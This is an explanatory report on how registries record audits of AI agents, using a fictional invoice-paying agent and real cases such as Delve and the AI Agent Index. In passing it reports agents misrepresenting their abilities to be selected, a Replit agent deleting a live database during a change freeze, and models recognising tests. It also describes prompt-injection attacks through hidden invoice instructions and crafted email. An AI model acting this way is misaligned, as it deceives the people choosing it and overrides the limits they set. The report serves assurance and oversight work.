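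TÜV Rheinland sees itself as a victim of PIP, the breast implant manufacturer. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV Rheinland too, and that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. Both points are compatible with the French rulings. But the second is a problem for anyone who relied on the certificate, because patients want to know what is inside their implants, and verifying procedures did not test that.

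An audit of the invoice agent could have the same gap. Suppose an auditor reviews the vendor's procedure for approving payments, finds it well written, and is shown examples of approvals by the vendor's staff. She could truthfully describe her report's scope as "controls over payments". Comparing the number of payments above €5,000 in the bank's ledger with the number of approvals would be like comparing gel purchases with implants. That check might take an afternoon, but a reader could not tell from the stated scope whether she had done it.

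### Identical reports

TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory, but some other reports may have had no real examination behind them. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused the compliance company Delve of helping hundreds of clients obtain such reports. These were mostly SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Software companies commonly need one before large customers will buy from them.

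DeepDelver (2026), who claims to work for a former or current client, based much of the case in *Delve* on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the audited company had supplied a description of itself.

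The most telling evidence comes from 259 reports of a stricter type, in which the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period, here about three months. According to DeepDelver, all 259 contained the same results. Each stated that the auditor could not test how the client deleted departing customers' data because no customer had left. Each also recorded no security incidents and no significant changes in key staff during the period. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

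Delve denied the accusations in *Response to Misleading Claims*. The company said that it issues no reports and that licensed auditors independently test the controls and reach their own opinions. It attributed the overlap in wording to standard sets of controls and to templates supplied by auditors. It said the pre-filled minutes and policies on its platform were starting points for clients to edit, not evidence.

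In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, conceded more, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work, and offered every active client a free new audit. Kaushik also confirmed that the spreadsheet was Delve's, but said an attacker had stolen it after buying Delve's service under false pretences. He called the posts a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context.

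The two sides therefore agree that the spreadsheet is genuine, that Delve gave clients draft reports, and that the reports shared templates. They disagree about whether auditors tested anything before signing. Templates are a good explanation for identical lists of controls and even identical test procedures, but a poor one for identical results. If each of the 259 clients independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that none of them lost any would be about one in 600,000. Neither of Delve's statements explained these results. The identical results are strong evidence that somebody copied this conclusion without checking it, but they do not prove that no auditor ever tested any control, or that Delve's managers knew.

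If the allegations against Delve are correct, a client got the same clean report whether its security was good or bad, so the likelihood ratio was exactly 1. Yet each report named a system, a period and a set of criteria, so a registry that recorded whether a report existed and what it covered would have had a complete entry for each one. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that hundreds of companies might be relying on attestations that do not reflect real controls or testing.

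A buyer who saw only one of these reports would have had trouble noticing the problem, because each looks plausible alone. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, written by lawyers, advises buyers to ask whether the findings make sense, and notes that "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations should invite scrutiny. A buyer could make the second check only by comparing many reports.

### When there is no report

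The lack of a report is often no easier to interpret than having one. In the first example, 90% of safe agents and 60% of unsafe ones have the easy report. If every vendor had tried to get one, belief in the safety of an agent without it would fall from 50% to 20%. But if only one vendor in ten had applied, regardless of whether its agent was safe, and applicants succeeded at the same rates, belief would fall only to 49%.

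New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions to have the tool audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the audit. The audit reports an impact ratio for each group of applicants, which is the rate at which the tool selects that group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a published audit does not show that the tool met any required standard.

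Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found 18. Some of the other 373 employers may not use such a tool. Some may use one but have decided that the law does not apply, because it gives them much discretion to decide whether a tool influences decisions enough to count. Others may be breaking the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so the researchers could not call a missing audit a violation. They named this condition "null compliance".

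The employers' discretion also affects which audits are published. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may be that fair, but an employer whose ratio is 0.5 has a strong reason to conclude that the law does not cover its tool, so the published audits may overrepresent tools with high ratios.

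Even official checks for missing audits can disagree. New York City's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) reported that state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Checking whether a report exists is easy once everyone agrees on who should have one, but deciding who should have one was difficult in New York.

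An empty field in a registry of AI agents could mean that the vendor failed an audit, never commissioned one, keeps the report confidential, or is too small to afford one. The finance director can rule out some of these by asking the vendor. Until she does, the empty field is weak evidence either way about the agent's safety.

### Grading evidence in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem when they read research, because published trials range from excellent to worthless. Many medical organisations now use a common method called GRADE (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) to rate how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. Raters take one outcome at a time, such as deaths from stroke, and rate the evidence for it as high, moderate, low or very low.

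Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Evidence from studies that only observe patients starts at low, but can rise, for example if the effect is very large. The raters then consider five reasons to lower the level. A serious concern usually lowers it by one level and a very serious one by two.

The same five reasons apply to an audit. Suppose the June auditors gave the invoice agent 300 doctored invoices and it paid none of them. The director wants to know how confident she can be that it would pay fewer than one fraudulent invoice in a thousand.

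| Reason to lower the level | In medicine | For the June audit | Levels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the study | The vendor supplied the doctored invoices | 1 |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody knows why | Another customer ran a similar test and got the same result | 0 |
| Indirectness | The patients, treatment or outcome differ from the ones in question | The agent has since had a new model and a tool for editing the supplier file | 1 |
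| Imprecision | Too few patients to pin down the effect | 300 clean runs allow a failure rate of up to 1%, ten times her limit | 1 |
| Publication bias | Researchers leave unfavourable results unpublished | The vendor will not say how many audits it commissioned | Unknown |

Evidence that started at high would end at very low. The reasons are more useful to the director than the grade because they show her what to fix. Rerunning the test on the December version would fix the indirectness but not the other two problems. Testing the current version on 3,000 invoices designed by the auditor would fix all three if the agent again paid none.

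Publication bias could matter more than its place at the end of the list suggests. In the first example, 5% of unsafe agents pass a demanding audit. Suppose a vendor can commission several such audits, with independent results, and publish only one that its agent passes. With five attempts, an unsafe agent has a 23% chance of passing at least once, and the published report raises belief that the agent is safe from 50% to 82%, compared with 94% for a single audit. With 20 attempts, the chance is 64% and belief rises only to 61%, about as much as for the easy report. The published audit could be equally good whether the vendor commissioned one, five or 20.

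GRADE does not transfer perfectly to AI audits. Its agreed starting point is the randomised trial, and nobody has established an equivalent for audits. An assessor who started the June audit at moderate would reach very low after two deductions instead of three. Some problems with agents also don't fit clearly under one item on the list. If the agent recognised that it was being tested, a rater might count that as indirectness or as a risk of bias.

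### Do raters agree?

*Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations II* (Atkins, Briss and colleagues, 2005) describes an early trial of GRADE in which 17 people judged the evidence on 12 medical questions. Their agreement varied by question, from none beyond chance to very good (0 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They easily settled most of their disagreements by discussion.

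Later results were better. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, trained 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE, then asked them to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. The raters first gave their overall impression and then worked through the GRADE criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability rose from 0.31 for first impressions to 0.66 with the criteria among the students, and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the GRADE members.

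Explicit criteria more than doubled agreement among the medical raters, and experience without such criteria did not help. Raters of AI audits will probably agree less at first, because the medical raters had training, a shared method and published trials in a familiar format, while two AI audits may have little in common.

Agreement on ratings also does not make them right. A good rating should predict which findings will hold up. In *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2016) tested whether estimates with higher grades changed less as new studies appeared, and found that the grades predicted this poorly. Medicine has had decades of later trials to test its grades against, but AI agents may change several times a year, so the system that was rated will often be gone before anyone learns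 whether the rating was right.

### The case for recording only presence and scope

These difficulties give a registry a good reason not to rate quality. A clerk can confirm with one email to the audit firm that a report exists, and can copy the version, the period and the list of systems from its opening pages. Two clerks will nearly always write down the same thing. If a clerk makes a mistake, the vendor can point to the page and the clerk can correct it in minutes.

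An expert needs hours or days to rate a report's quality, and even a careful expert may be wrong. The most serious faults can be invisible in the report's text. A rater who checked whether the Delve reports described a test for every control would have found one each time. TÜV Rheinland could have described its audits of PIP accurately without mentioning the gel. Once vendors know what earns a high rating, their auditors will learn to include it in their reports.

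Strict review is also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. According to Edelman, it later closed its privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because too few sites had chosen to take part. Its other seal covered about 50,000 sites, with less scrutiny of each, and its members were somewhat less trustworthy.

Edelman calls certifiers "captured" when the companies they certify pay them. A registry that charged vendors for a listing would have the same incentive to rate them generously, because a vendor with a low rating could threaten to leave. If the registry records only whether a report exists and what it covers, its staff have much less room to favour a vendor.

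A registry that rates audits might also face liability, either to buyers who lost money after it rated an audit "high" or to a vendor whose audit it rated "low". TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates, which suggests that the company understood the risk of being wrong. TÜV Rheinland had no such protection. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence announced that it had accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected another 6,205 because their documents did not establish that they had the certified model. The Cour de cassation later reopened the question of damages. Edelman, however, regards liability for careless certificates as a remedy, since a certifier that pays for its mistakes has a reason to check.

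A rating can be wrong fairly often and still help, which weakens the argument from error. Suppose that, in the first example, half of all agents seek the easy report and half undergo the demanding audit, regardless of whether they are safe. A reader who knows only that an agent has a report should raise her belief in its safety from 50% to 72%. Suppose a rater then labels each report "strong" or "weak" and gets one in five wrong. Her belief should rise to 84% if the label is "strong" and fall to 64% if it is "weak". She does better with the labels than without them, provided she knows the error rate and does not read "strong" as a guarantee.

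The arguments from capture and liability are harder to answer, because both problems get worse as more people rely on the rating. They count most against a single overall grade, which a vendor can advertise and a buyer can cite in court. But many of the facts that determine quality are as easy to record as scope. An auditor knows whether she chose the test invoices herself, saw the bank's records and announced her visits. In 2008, a clerk could have recorded that TÜV Rheinland had announced all eight of its visits to PIP and had never examined the company's business records, without grading anyone.

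## What do registries record about assurance, and how do readers take it?

The finance director's registry is invented, but several real registries exist or are planned. They differ in what they record and who supplies the information, and few record facts like whether an auditor announced her visits.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, on subjects ranging from price to safety tests.

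Seven of the researchers divided the fields among themselves. Each filled in their share for all 30 agents, so that one person applied the same standard to every agent. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test the agents. A second researcher then reviewed every entry. The reviewer and the original researcher disagreed on 37 entries (under 3%) and settled these by discussion. The team also had the model GPT-5.2 search the web to find possible errors in the entries, and people checked its suggestions.

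The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% of the companies had responded by publication, and they gave substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. Most entries therefore record what outsiders could find, without the developer's confirmation.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, for a total of 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%). This share was highest for agents that automate business processes (66%) and lowest for chat assistants (44%). The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent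 itself for only four of them.

Even counting what developers have published can be hard. Staufer and colleagues list four agents with their own system card, a developer's published account of a system's tests and risks, but say elsewhere in the paper that there are two. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198 empty fields and five agents with known security incidents or concerns, while the paper gives 227 and eight.

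The total of 135 empty fields also combines different kinds of gap. One of the eight safety fields is for known incidents, so it is empty for an agent that has none. Up to 22 of the 135 empty fields could therefore be a good sign, because 22 of the 30 agents had no known incidents.

### What "none found" means

The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information, and "None" when they confirmed that something does not exist. Outside firms may have thoroughly tested some of the 23 agents without third-party testing information. A vendor might show its test report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, or publish it in a language the researchers did not search. The researchers read English and Mandarin sources, and caution that Chinese developers' compliance may not be public.

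Readers can easily confuse the two meanings. The University of Cambridge wrote that developers were "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. That phrase implies the evidence exists, but some developers may never have run the tests.

An empty field is weak evidence either way, as with New York's missing bias audits. A developer with a good report had four weeks to point the researchers to it, but most companies did not answer.

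Readers can also misread a filled field. Staufer and colleagues record compliance with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 separately from third-party testing of the agent. They found at least one such standard for 25 of the 30 agents, but documented third-party testing for only three. A vendor could truthfully call its agent "independently audited" based on the compliance field alone, even if nobody outside the company had tested what the agent does.

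The evidence in a field may also be about something other than the agent. The third-party testing field for Claude Code, a programming agent, cites a red-teaming benchmark in the system card for Opus 4.5, one of the models Claude Code can use. A reader who saw only that the field was filled in might think someone had tested Claude Code as a whole.

The finance director would not find her invoice agent in the Index, which leaves out agents built for a single domain. She might find the platform the vendor built it on. For such platforms, the Index describes the most capable agent a customer could easily set up, and that agent may have different permissions from hers.

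### AgentHub's manifests

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer et al., 2025) proposes a registry in which publishers describe their own agents in a manifest, a machine-readable file that lists each agent's abilities, permissions and dependencies. When someone publishes an agent, the registry's software checks that the manifest has the required fields in the right format, but it cannot verify that their contents are true. The manifest would pass even if the invoice agent's vendor declared a €5,000 payment limit that the agent's software does not enforce.

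The proposal handles scope better than the Index does. Each piece of evidence belongs to one version of the agent, identified by a hash of its manifest, so an audit of version 2.4 would not carry over unnoticed to version 2.5. The evidence record also contains the test's method, inputs and outputs so that others can repeat it. A separate log shows when a version has been withdrawn and why. But if an administrator at the finance director's company relaxes a filter, the vendor's manifest may stay the same, in which case the registry would still match the old evidence to the changed agent.

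Pautsch and colleagues also suggest badges for audits and other checks, to help people choose between agents. A badge is quicker to read than an evidence record, but on its own it shows only that an audit exists.

So far, the researchers have tested only whether the registry can find the right agent for a task. They wrote 24 requests, each with one best match among eight agents. A text search ranked the right agent first for 20 of them (83%) in about half a second. When they added interviews with the leading candidates, accuracy fell to 74% and each search took 101 seconds. The drop is only two or three requests, so it could be chance. But the researchers also observed that agents could misrepresent their abilities to get selected, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own answers as evidence of its abilities.

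### The EU database

The EU's AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to recruit staff or assess people's credit. The European Commission's *Article 71* states that the Commission maintains the database but providers enter the data. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49*. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

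An entry can include the provider's declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and details of a certificate if a notified body has issued one. Notified bodies are the type of certifier that approved PIP's quality system. For most of the listed uses, however, the Act lets providers assess their own systems. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions an independent audit report, but that report is about how the database itself functions. A reader who heard that the database had been "independently audited" could easily think that somebody had checked the entries.

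In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates. The main rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, regardless of whether technical standards are ready. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* describes the duty to register as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what providers have to register before then. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a system from the absence of an entry today.

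The same regulation shortened some entries. A provider may conclude that its system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task, but must still register it. The original form, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, included a field for a short summary of the provider's reasons, which the European Union has deleted. The provider must still keep its assessment, and national authorities can ask for it. The public will see the provider's conclusion but not the summary of reasons, which was the part of the entry that an outsider could have challenged. The change saves companies some paperwork.

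### STAR's two levels

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has run a registry called STAR for cloud services since 2011 and extended it to AI in 2025. At level 1, a provider publishes its own answers to a standard questionnaire about its security controls. At level 2, an outside auditor examines the controls, usually as an extension of an ISO 27001 certification or a SOC 2 examination.

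The two levels separate a company's account of itself from a third party's, which many listings don't do. But they are a crude guide to quality, because a careful auditor and a careless one both produce a level 2 entry. If an auditor copied its conclusions from a template without testing anything, as Delve's accuser alleged about hundreds of SOC 2 reports, the level would not show it. A detailed and honest level 1 questionnaire could then be more informative than the level 2 entry.

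### Counting failures instead

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate reports of AI agent incidents from 17 kinds of source. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. Each record needs a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check does not measure how often two people labelling independently would agree.

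The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. In one record, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
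| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported to the vendor or disclosed by it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Across all the records, 38% involved real harm. That figure depends on who publishes, so it is not the share of agents, or even of failures, that cause harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved real harm. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of those records, none of which involved real harm, and leaving them out raises the share to 31%.

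Readers also can't turn the counts into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without an incident. For example, the registry might have five records for one vendor's payment agent and one for a rival's. If the first agent made 50 million payments and the second made 1 million, the first has only a tenth as many records per payment.

Vendors that disclose their faults openly have more registry records than vendors that keep quiet. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest. A correction process independent of the company was not yet running when they finalized the data.

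The records are more useful for checking what a test covers. Kumar and colleagues compared them with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that all involve an attacker. None of those cases resembles the 92 recorded failures that had no attacker. The finance director could likewise ask whether the June audit covered only attacks by fraudsters, or also cases where an agent pays the wrong supplier with no fraudster involved.

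| Registry | Presence | Scope | Quality | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index | Yes | In short notes | Not rated | The researchers, against public documents |
| AgentHub (proposed) | Yes | Yes, by version | Not rated, but the method is on record | Software checks the format; others can repeat the tests |
| EU database | Yes | Partly | Not rated | Providers supply the entries; authorities can investigate |
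| STAR | Yes | The service and its controls | Only whether a third party was involved | The provider at level 1, an auditor at level 2 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Of failures, not assurance evidence | Yes, by type of failure | Confidence in the source | Two reviewers, against a quotation |

### How a listing turns into an endorsement

Older registries show how people read such entries. ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine, publishes sponsors' descriptions of their medical studies. Its staff check entries for completeness and obvious errors but do not judge whether a study is safe or scientifically sound.

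Some clinics have used listings on ClinicalTrials.gov as advertising. In *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and "pay-to-participate" clinical studies* (2017), the bioethicist Leigh Turner documented companies that registered studies of unproven stem cell treatments and charged patients to take part. In the same year, Kuriyan, Albini and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* three women who had severe vision loss after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into their eyes. Each had paid $5,000. A study of such injections was listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, and at least one of the women believed she was taking part in a trial.

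The site carries a warning that a listing does not mean the US government has evaluated the study. But a patient may first hear of the listing from the clinic, which has no reason to repeat the warning. A vendor could likewise put "listed in the public registry of AI agents" in its brochure and leave out all the registry's caveats about the limits of an entry.

American rules on medical devices restrict what registered companies may say, so that readers don't mistake registration for approval. Device makers must register their factories with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under 21 CFR 807.39, any statement that creates an impression of official approval because of that registration is misleading and counts as misbranding. The rule applies wherever the company makes the statement, including in brochures, where a disclaimer on the FDA's website would not appear. The rule has not ended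 the practice of implying approval, and the FDA has had to warn about firms that sell official-looking registration certificates, which the agency does not issue.

Readers can also misunderstand a sign when no seller has misled them. For years, web browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of a site with an encrypted connection. The padlock meant that outsiders could not easily read or alter data on its way to the site. Fraudsters could get one too, so it did not mean that the site was honest. Google reported in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that only 11% of participants in its 2021 study correctly understood the padlock's precise meaning. By then nearly all phishing sites used encrypted connections, so the padlock's likelihood ratio as evidence of honesty was close to 1.

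In September 2023, Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral settings icon but kept the "Not secure" label for unencrypted sites. It could do this because encryption had become so common that its absence was more informative than its presence. Audits of AI agents are far from that common. The study measured what people understood about the padlock, and does not show how many gave a password to a fraudster because of it.

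### Do disclaimers work?

The closest evidence comes from research on dietary supplement labels. American labels that make certain health claims must state that the FDA has not evaluated those claims, which is almost the same message as on ClinicalTrials.gov. Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research on these labels and put their conclusion in the title: *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*.

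Some warnings do change behaviour. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings in real use. Chrome users continued past about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but past 70% of warnings about faulty encryption certificates. The warnings that worked best interrupted people and named a specific danger, whereas a line at the foot of a registry page does neither. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it can't show how many people the warnings stopped.

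Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that people believed false headlines less when a warning was attached, but believed false headlines without a warning slightly more than if no headline had carried one. If a registry put caveats only on the entries its staff had time to examine, readers might assume the others were approved.

None of these experiments involved buyers of AI agents, who may read more carefully than people choosing vitamins and have more money at stake. A registry could cheaply test how these buyers read its entries by repeating Google's approach. It could show finance directors an entry with a 92% score and an audit report, and ask whether anyone has checked that the agent will not pay a fraudster. If most answer yes when the entry contains no such check, the disclaimer has failed, even if its authors think it is clear.

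## How can a registry entry state what its evidence does not show?

A registry can record the specific limits of each piece of evidence next to the result. A general disclaimer such as "Listing does not imply endorsement" applies equally to a careful audit and a worthless one, so it doesn't help a reader judge a particular report.

Two reporting standards supply most of the fields an entry needs to state what its evidence does not show. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) lists what AI developers should disclose about benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The list, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts, includes the exact version, the active safeguards, the number of runs, the grading method and the results that would have counted against the conclusion. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) adds the circumstances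 of an audit, such as who chose and paid the auditors and what access they had. Both standards concern how fully people report their work, not how well they did it. A complete entry can therefore describe a poor audit, but it lets readers see why the audit is poor.

### The invoice agent's entry

The entry for the June audit might look like this. The audit firm, Orrin Vale, is fictional.

| Field | Entry | Misreading it prevents |
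|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Version 2.4 with its June model; supplier file read-only; €5,000 limit; hidden-text filter on | "The agent I'm running has passed an audit" |
| Claim tested | The agent pays no invoice that contains a hidden instruction to skip the purchase order; a single payment would refute this | "The agent resists fraud" |
| Method | The auditor ran the vendor's own set of hostile invoices in a test account and checked a simulated bank's ledger | "The auditor designed the attacks" |
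| Runs and failures | 312 hostile invoices started, 300 finished, none paid; 96 of 100 genuine invoices paid | "The agent never fails" |
| Assessor and payer | Orrin Vale; the vendor chose and paid the firm | "The auditor had no reason to please the vendor" |
| Access | The test account and its logs; no source code, no customer's bank records | "The auditor saw everything" |
| Vendor's rights over the report | Could redact it or block publication; blacked out two pages | "The auditor could publish any bad news" |
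| Dates | Tests 8–12 June 2026; report 26 June | "This describes the agent today" |
| Conditions that void the result | Any change to the model, tools, payment limit, filter or instructions; otherwise it expires on 31 December 2026 | "The result holds until somebody disproves it" |
| Not tested | Changed account numbers; new suppliers | "They would have found that" |
| Full report | A link and the file's hash | "This summary is all there is" |

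The configuration has to include the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues note a concern that developers who test a model only with its safeguards on can make it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. In June, the filter may have removed the hostile instructions before the agent's model could read them. If so, the result would show that the filter works, but not how the model responds when an instruction gets through. The model's response matters to a company whose administrator relaxed the filter in November.

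The method field should also record any changes to a published test. For its report on the model o3, OpenAI changed the multiple-choice benchmark ProtocolQA to use open-ended questions, to make it harder and more realistic. The change may have improved the test, but a reader who did not know about it could wrongly compare the new scores with scores from the original version.

The entry includes genuine invoices because an agent that pays nothing would pass the hostile part perfectly. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same rule to auditors. They say a report should give both the share of faults an auditor detects and its rate of false alarms, or neither.

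The "Not tested" row is the most useful one for the director because it shows that the June audit did not cover changed account numbers, the fraud she is worried about. But if auditors write their own exclusions, they can list trivial ones and omit the one that matters. The registry could prevent this by setting a standard list of harms for each type of agent and requiring auditors to mark each harm as tested or not tested. For payment agents, the list could start with incidents that have already happened to them.

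Vendors sometimes have a good reason to withhold details. If a vendor published the hostile invoices, fraudsters could copy them. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing its statement. The entry would then name whoever had read the two blacked-out pages and say whether that reader thinks they change the conclusion.

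Every entry should display every field, including the empty ones. Otherwise, a vendor that admits it could block publication will look worse than a rival that never mentions the subject. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to early 2025. According to their scores, 13 contained nothing about the evaluators' access, and 17 contained nothing about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. Many were developers' reports on their own models, so readers can probably infer how the evaluators were chosen and paid, but the missing information about access is harder to excuse.

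### Genuine records of part of the evidence

A record can be authentic and still cover less than a reader assumes. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with measurements by Certisyn, a company that provides verification services. Certisyn keeps a register of 3,413 public web addresses and calculates a hash of what each one returns. Its software stops reading at 8,388,608 bytes. It had read exactly that many bytes from 74 addresses, so their content may have continued. Another eight readings were doubtful because the software had cut off compressed data that expanded beyond the limit.

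The hash of a truncated page is correct for the part the software read. Certisyn could sign it, and it would pass any check for tampering, but it would not be evidence about the whole page.

Certisyn also found 298 pages whose hash had changed between visits. The length of 294 of them had not changed, so comparing only lengths would have missed 99% of the changes. Similarly, an auditor of the invoice agent who checked only that the supplier file still had 400 suppliers would miss a fraudster replacing one supplier's account number.

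These figures come from a company's report on its own system, and they concern web pages, not audits. They still show that a signed record can be incomplete and that a plausible check can miss nearly every change.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore adopt Certisyn's proposal that each important record should declare its scope by answering three questions:

1. Did the observation finish?
2. From what population did it come?
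3. What did the observer exclude, and why?

For the June test, the entry would record that 12 of the 312 runs timed out, that the auditor excluded them because they produced no result, and that the vendor selected all the invoices. The agent paid none of the other 300 invoices, so the test rules out a payment rate above about 1% for invoices like these, at 95% confidence. But if the agent would have paid all 12 invoices in the excluded runs, the limit would be about 6%, which readers couldn't tell from an entry that contained only "0 of 300".

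If a record does not declare its scope, Ghanem and Al-Bander allow conclusions only about the part that somebody observed. They keep this declaration separate from their grades for independence, because someone can tamper with a complete record and an incomplete one can be genuine. They also want each audit report to state what share of its important records declare their scope.

### Status values

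The fields describe the evidence. The entry also needs a status for each item, to show how far the registry has checked it.

| Status | When the registry uses it | In the invoice agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Staff searched in stated places on a stated date and found nothing | Tests with changed account numbers |
| Not disclosed | The vendor declined to answer or keeps the document private | How many audits the vendor commissioned |
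| Claimed by the developer | The vendor made the claim, but staff have seen no supporting document | The 92% benchmark score |
| Document seen | Staff read the report, and its issuer confirmed that it is genuine | The June audit |
| Conclusion reproduced | Another party, independent of the vendor and the first assessor, repeated the work and reached the same conclusion | Nothing yet |

These labels are not grades. The disputed Delve reports could all have qualified for "document seen". "Conclusion reproduced" is stronger, but if the second assessor reused the vendor's 312 invoices, the new test would have the same gaps as the first.

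The status also doesn't show whether the result was good. Two laboratories could each find that an agent pays fraudsters, and "conclusion reproduced" would then mean that both had found the same failure. A green tick beside that status would mislead a hurried reader into thinking the agent had passed.

The result therefore needs a separate field. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, uses four values for evidence about engineering work: pass, fail, error and unknown. Koch also insists that a pass must not hide a fail for the same claim. If one audit clears the invoice agent and another finds it paying a fraudster, the entry should show both, even if the vendor links only to the first. Nobody has yet shown that Koch's scheme works better in production, but a registry could follow this rule about conflicting results with almost no extra work.

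A registry should never list an unknown result as a pass or a failure. Suppose it lists 20 payment agents, of which six have passed a test with changed account numbers, two have failed it and 12 have no known result. Counting the unknowns as passes would make 90% of the agents look safe against this fraud, while counting them as failures would make only 30% look safe. Leaving them out gives 75%, which is correct for the eight tested agents but may be far from the truth for all 20. The registry should publish all three counts.

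Showing "unknown" as "passed" would also reward a vendor for hiding a bad result. Showing it as "failed" would usefully push vendors to get tested, but it would also report a failure without evidence when a small vendor couldn't afford an audit. The director can still refuse to buy any agent with an unknown result, because she decides what risk to accept.

An unknown is more useful if the entry also explains how to resolve it. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, built a prototype that checks whether an organisation's agents are ready for use. When the prototype could not determine whether an agent's sources were up to date, it reported "unknown" and listed tests for the owner to run. When it could not inspect private settings, it listed the evidence it would need. The prototype gave the expected answer in all six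 test scenarios, but Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, so the result shows only that the approach is feasible.

Software can lose the distinction even when the registry entry records it. *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026) includes code for a registry that stores each agent's issuer, expiry date and status, along with hashes of its capabilities and policy. One function returns the full record. Another returns "true" only if the record is active and unexpired and its issuer is authorised. A "true" result therefore doesn't show how the agent performed. "False" could mean that the record expired yesterday, that someone suspended it after an incident, or that it never existed. A yes-or-no answer also cannot express verdicts such as Zhao's "undecidable". A registry's software should return the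 reason along with the answer.

### What a signature on software covers

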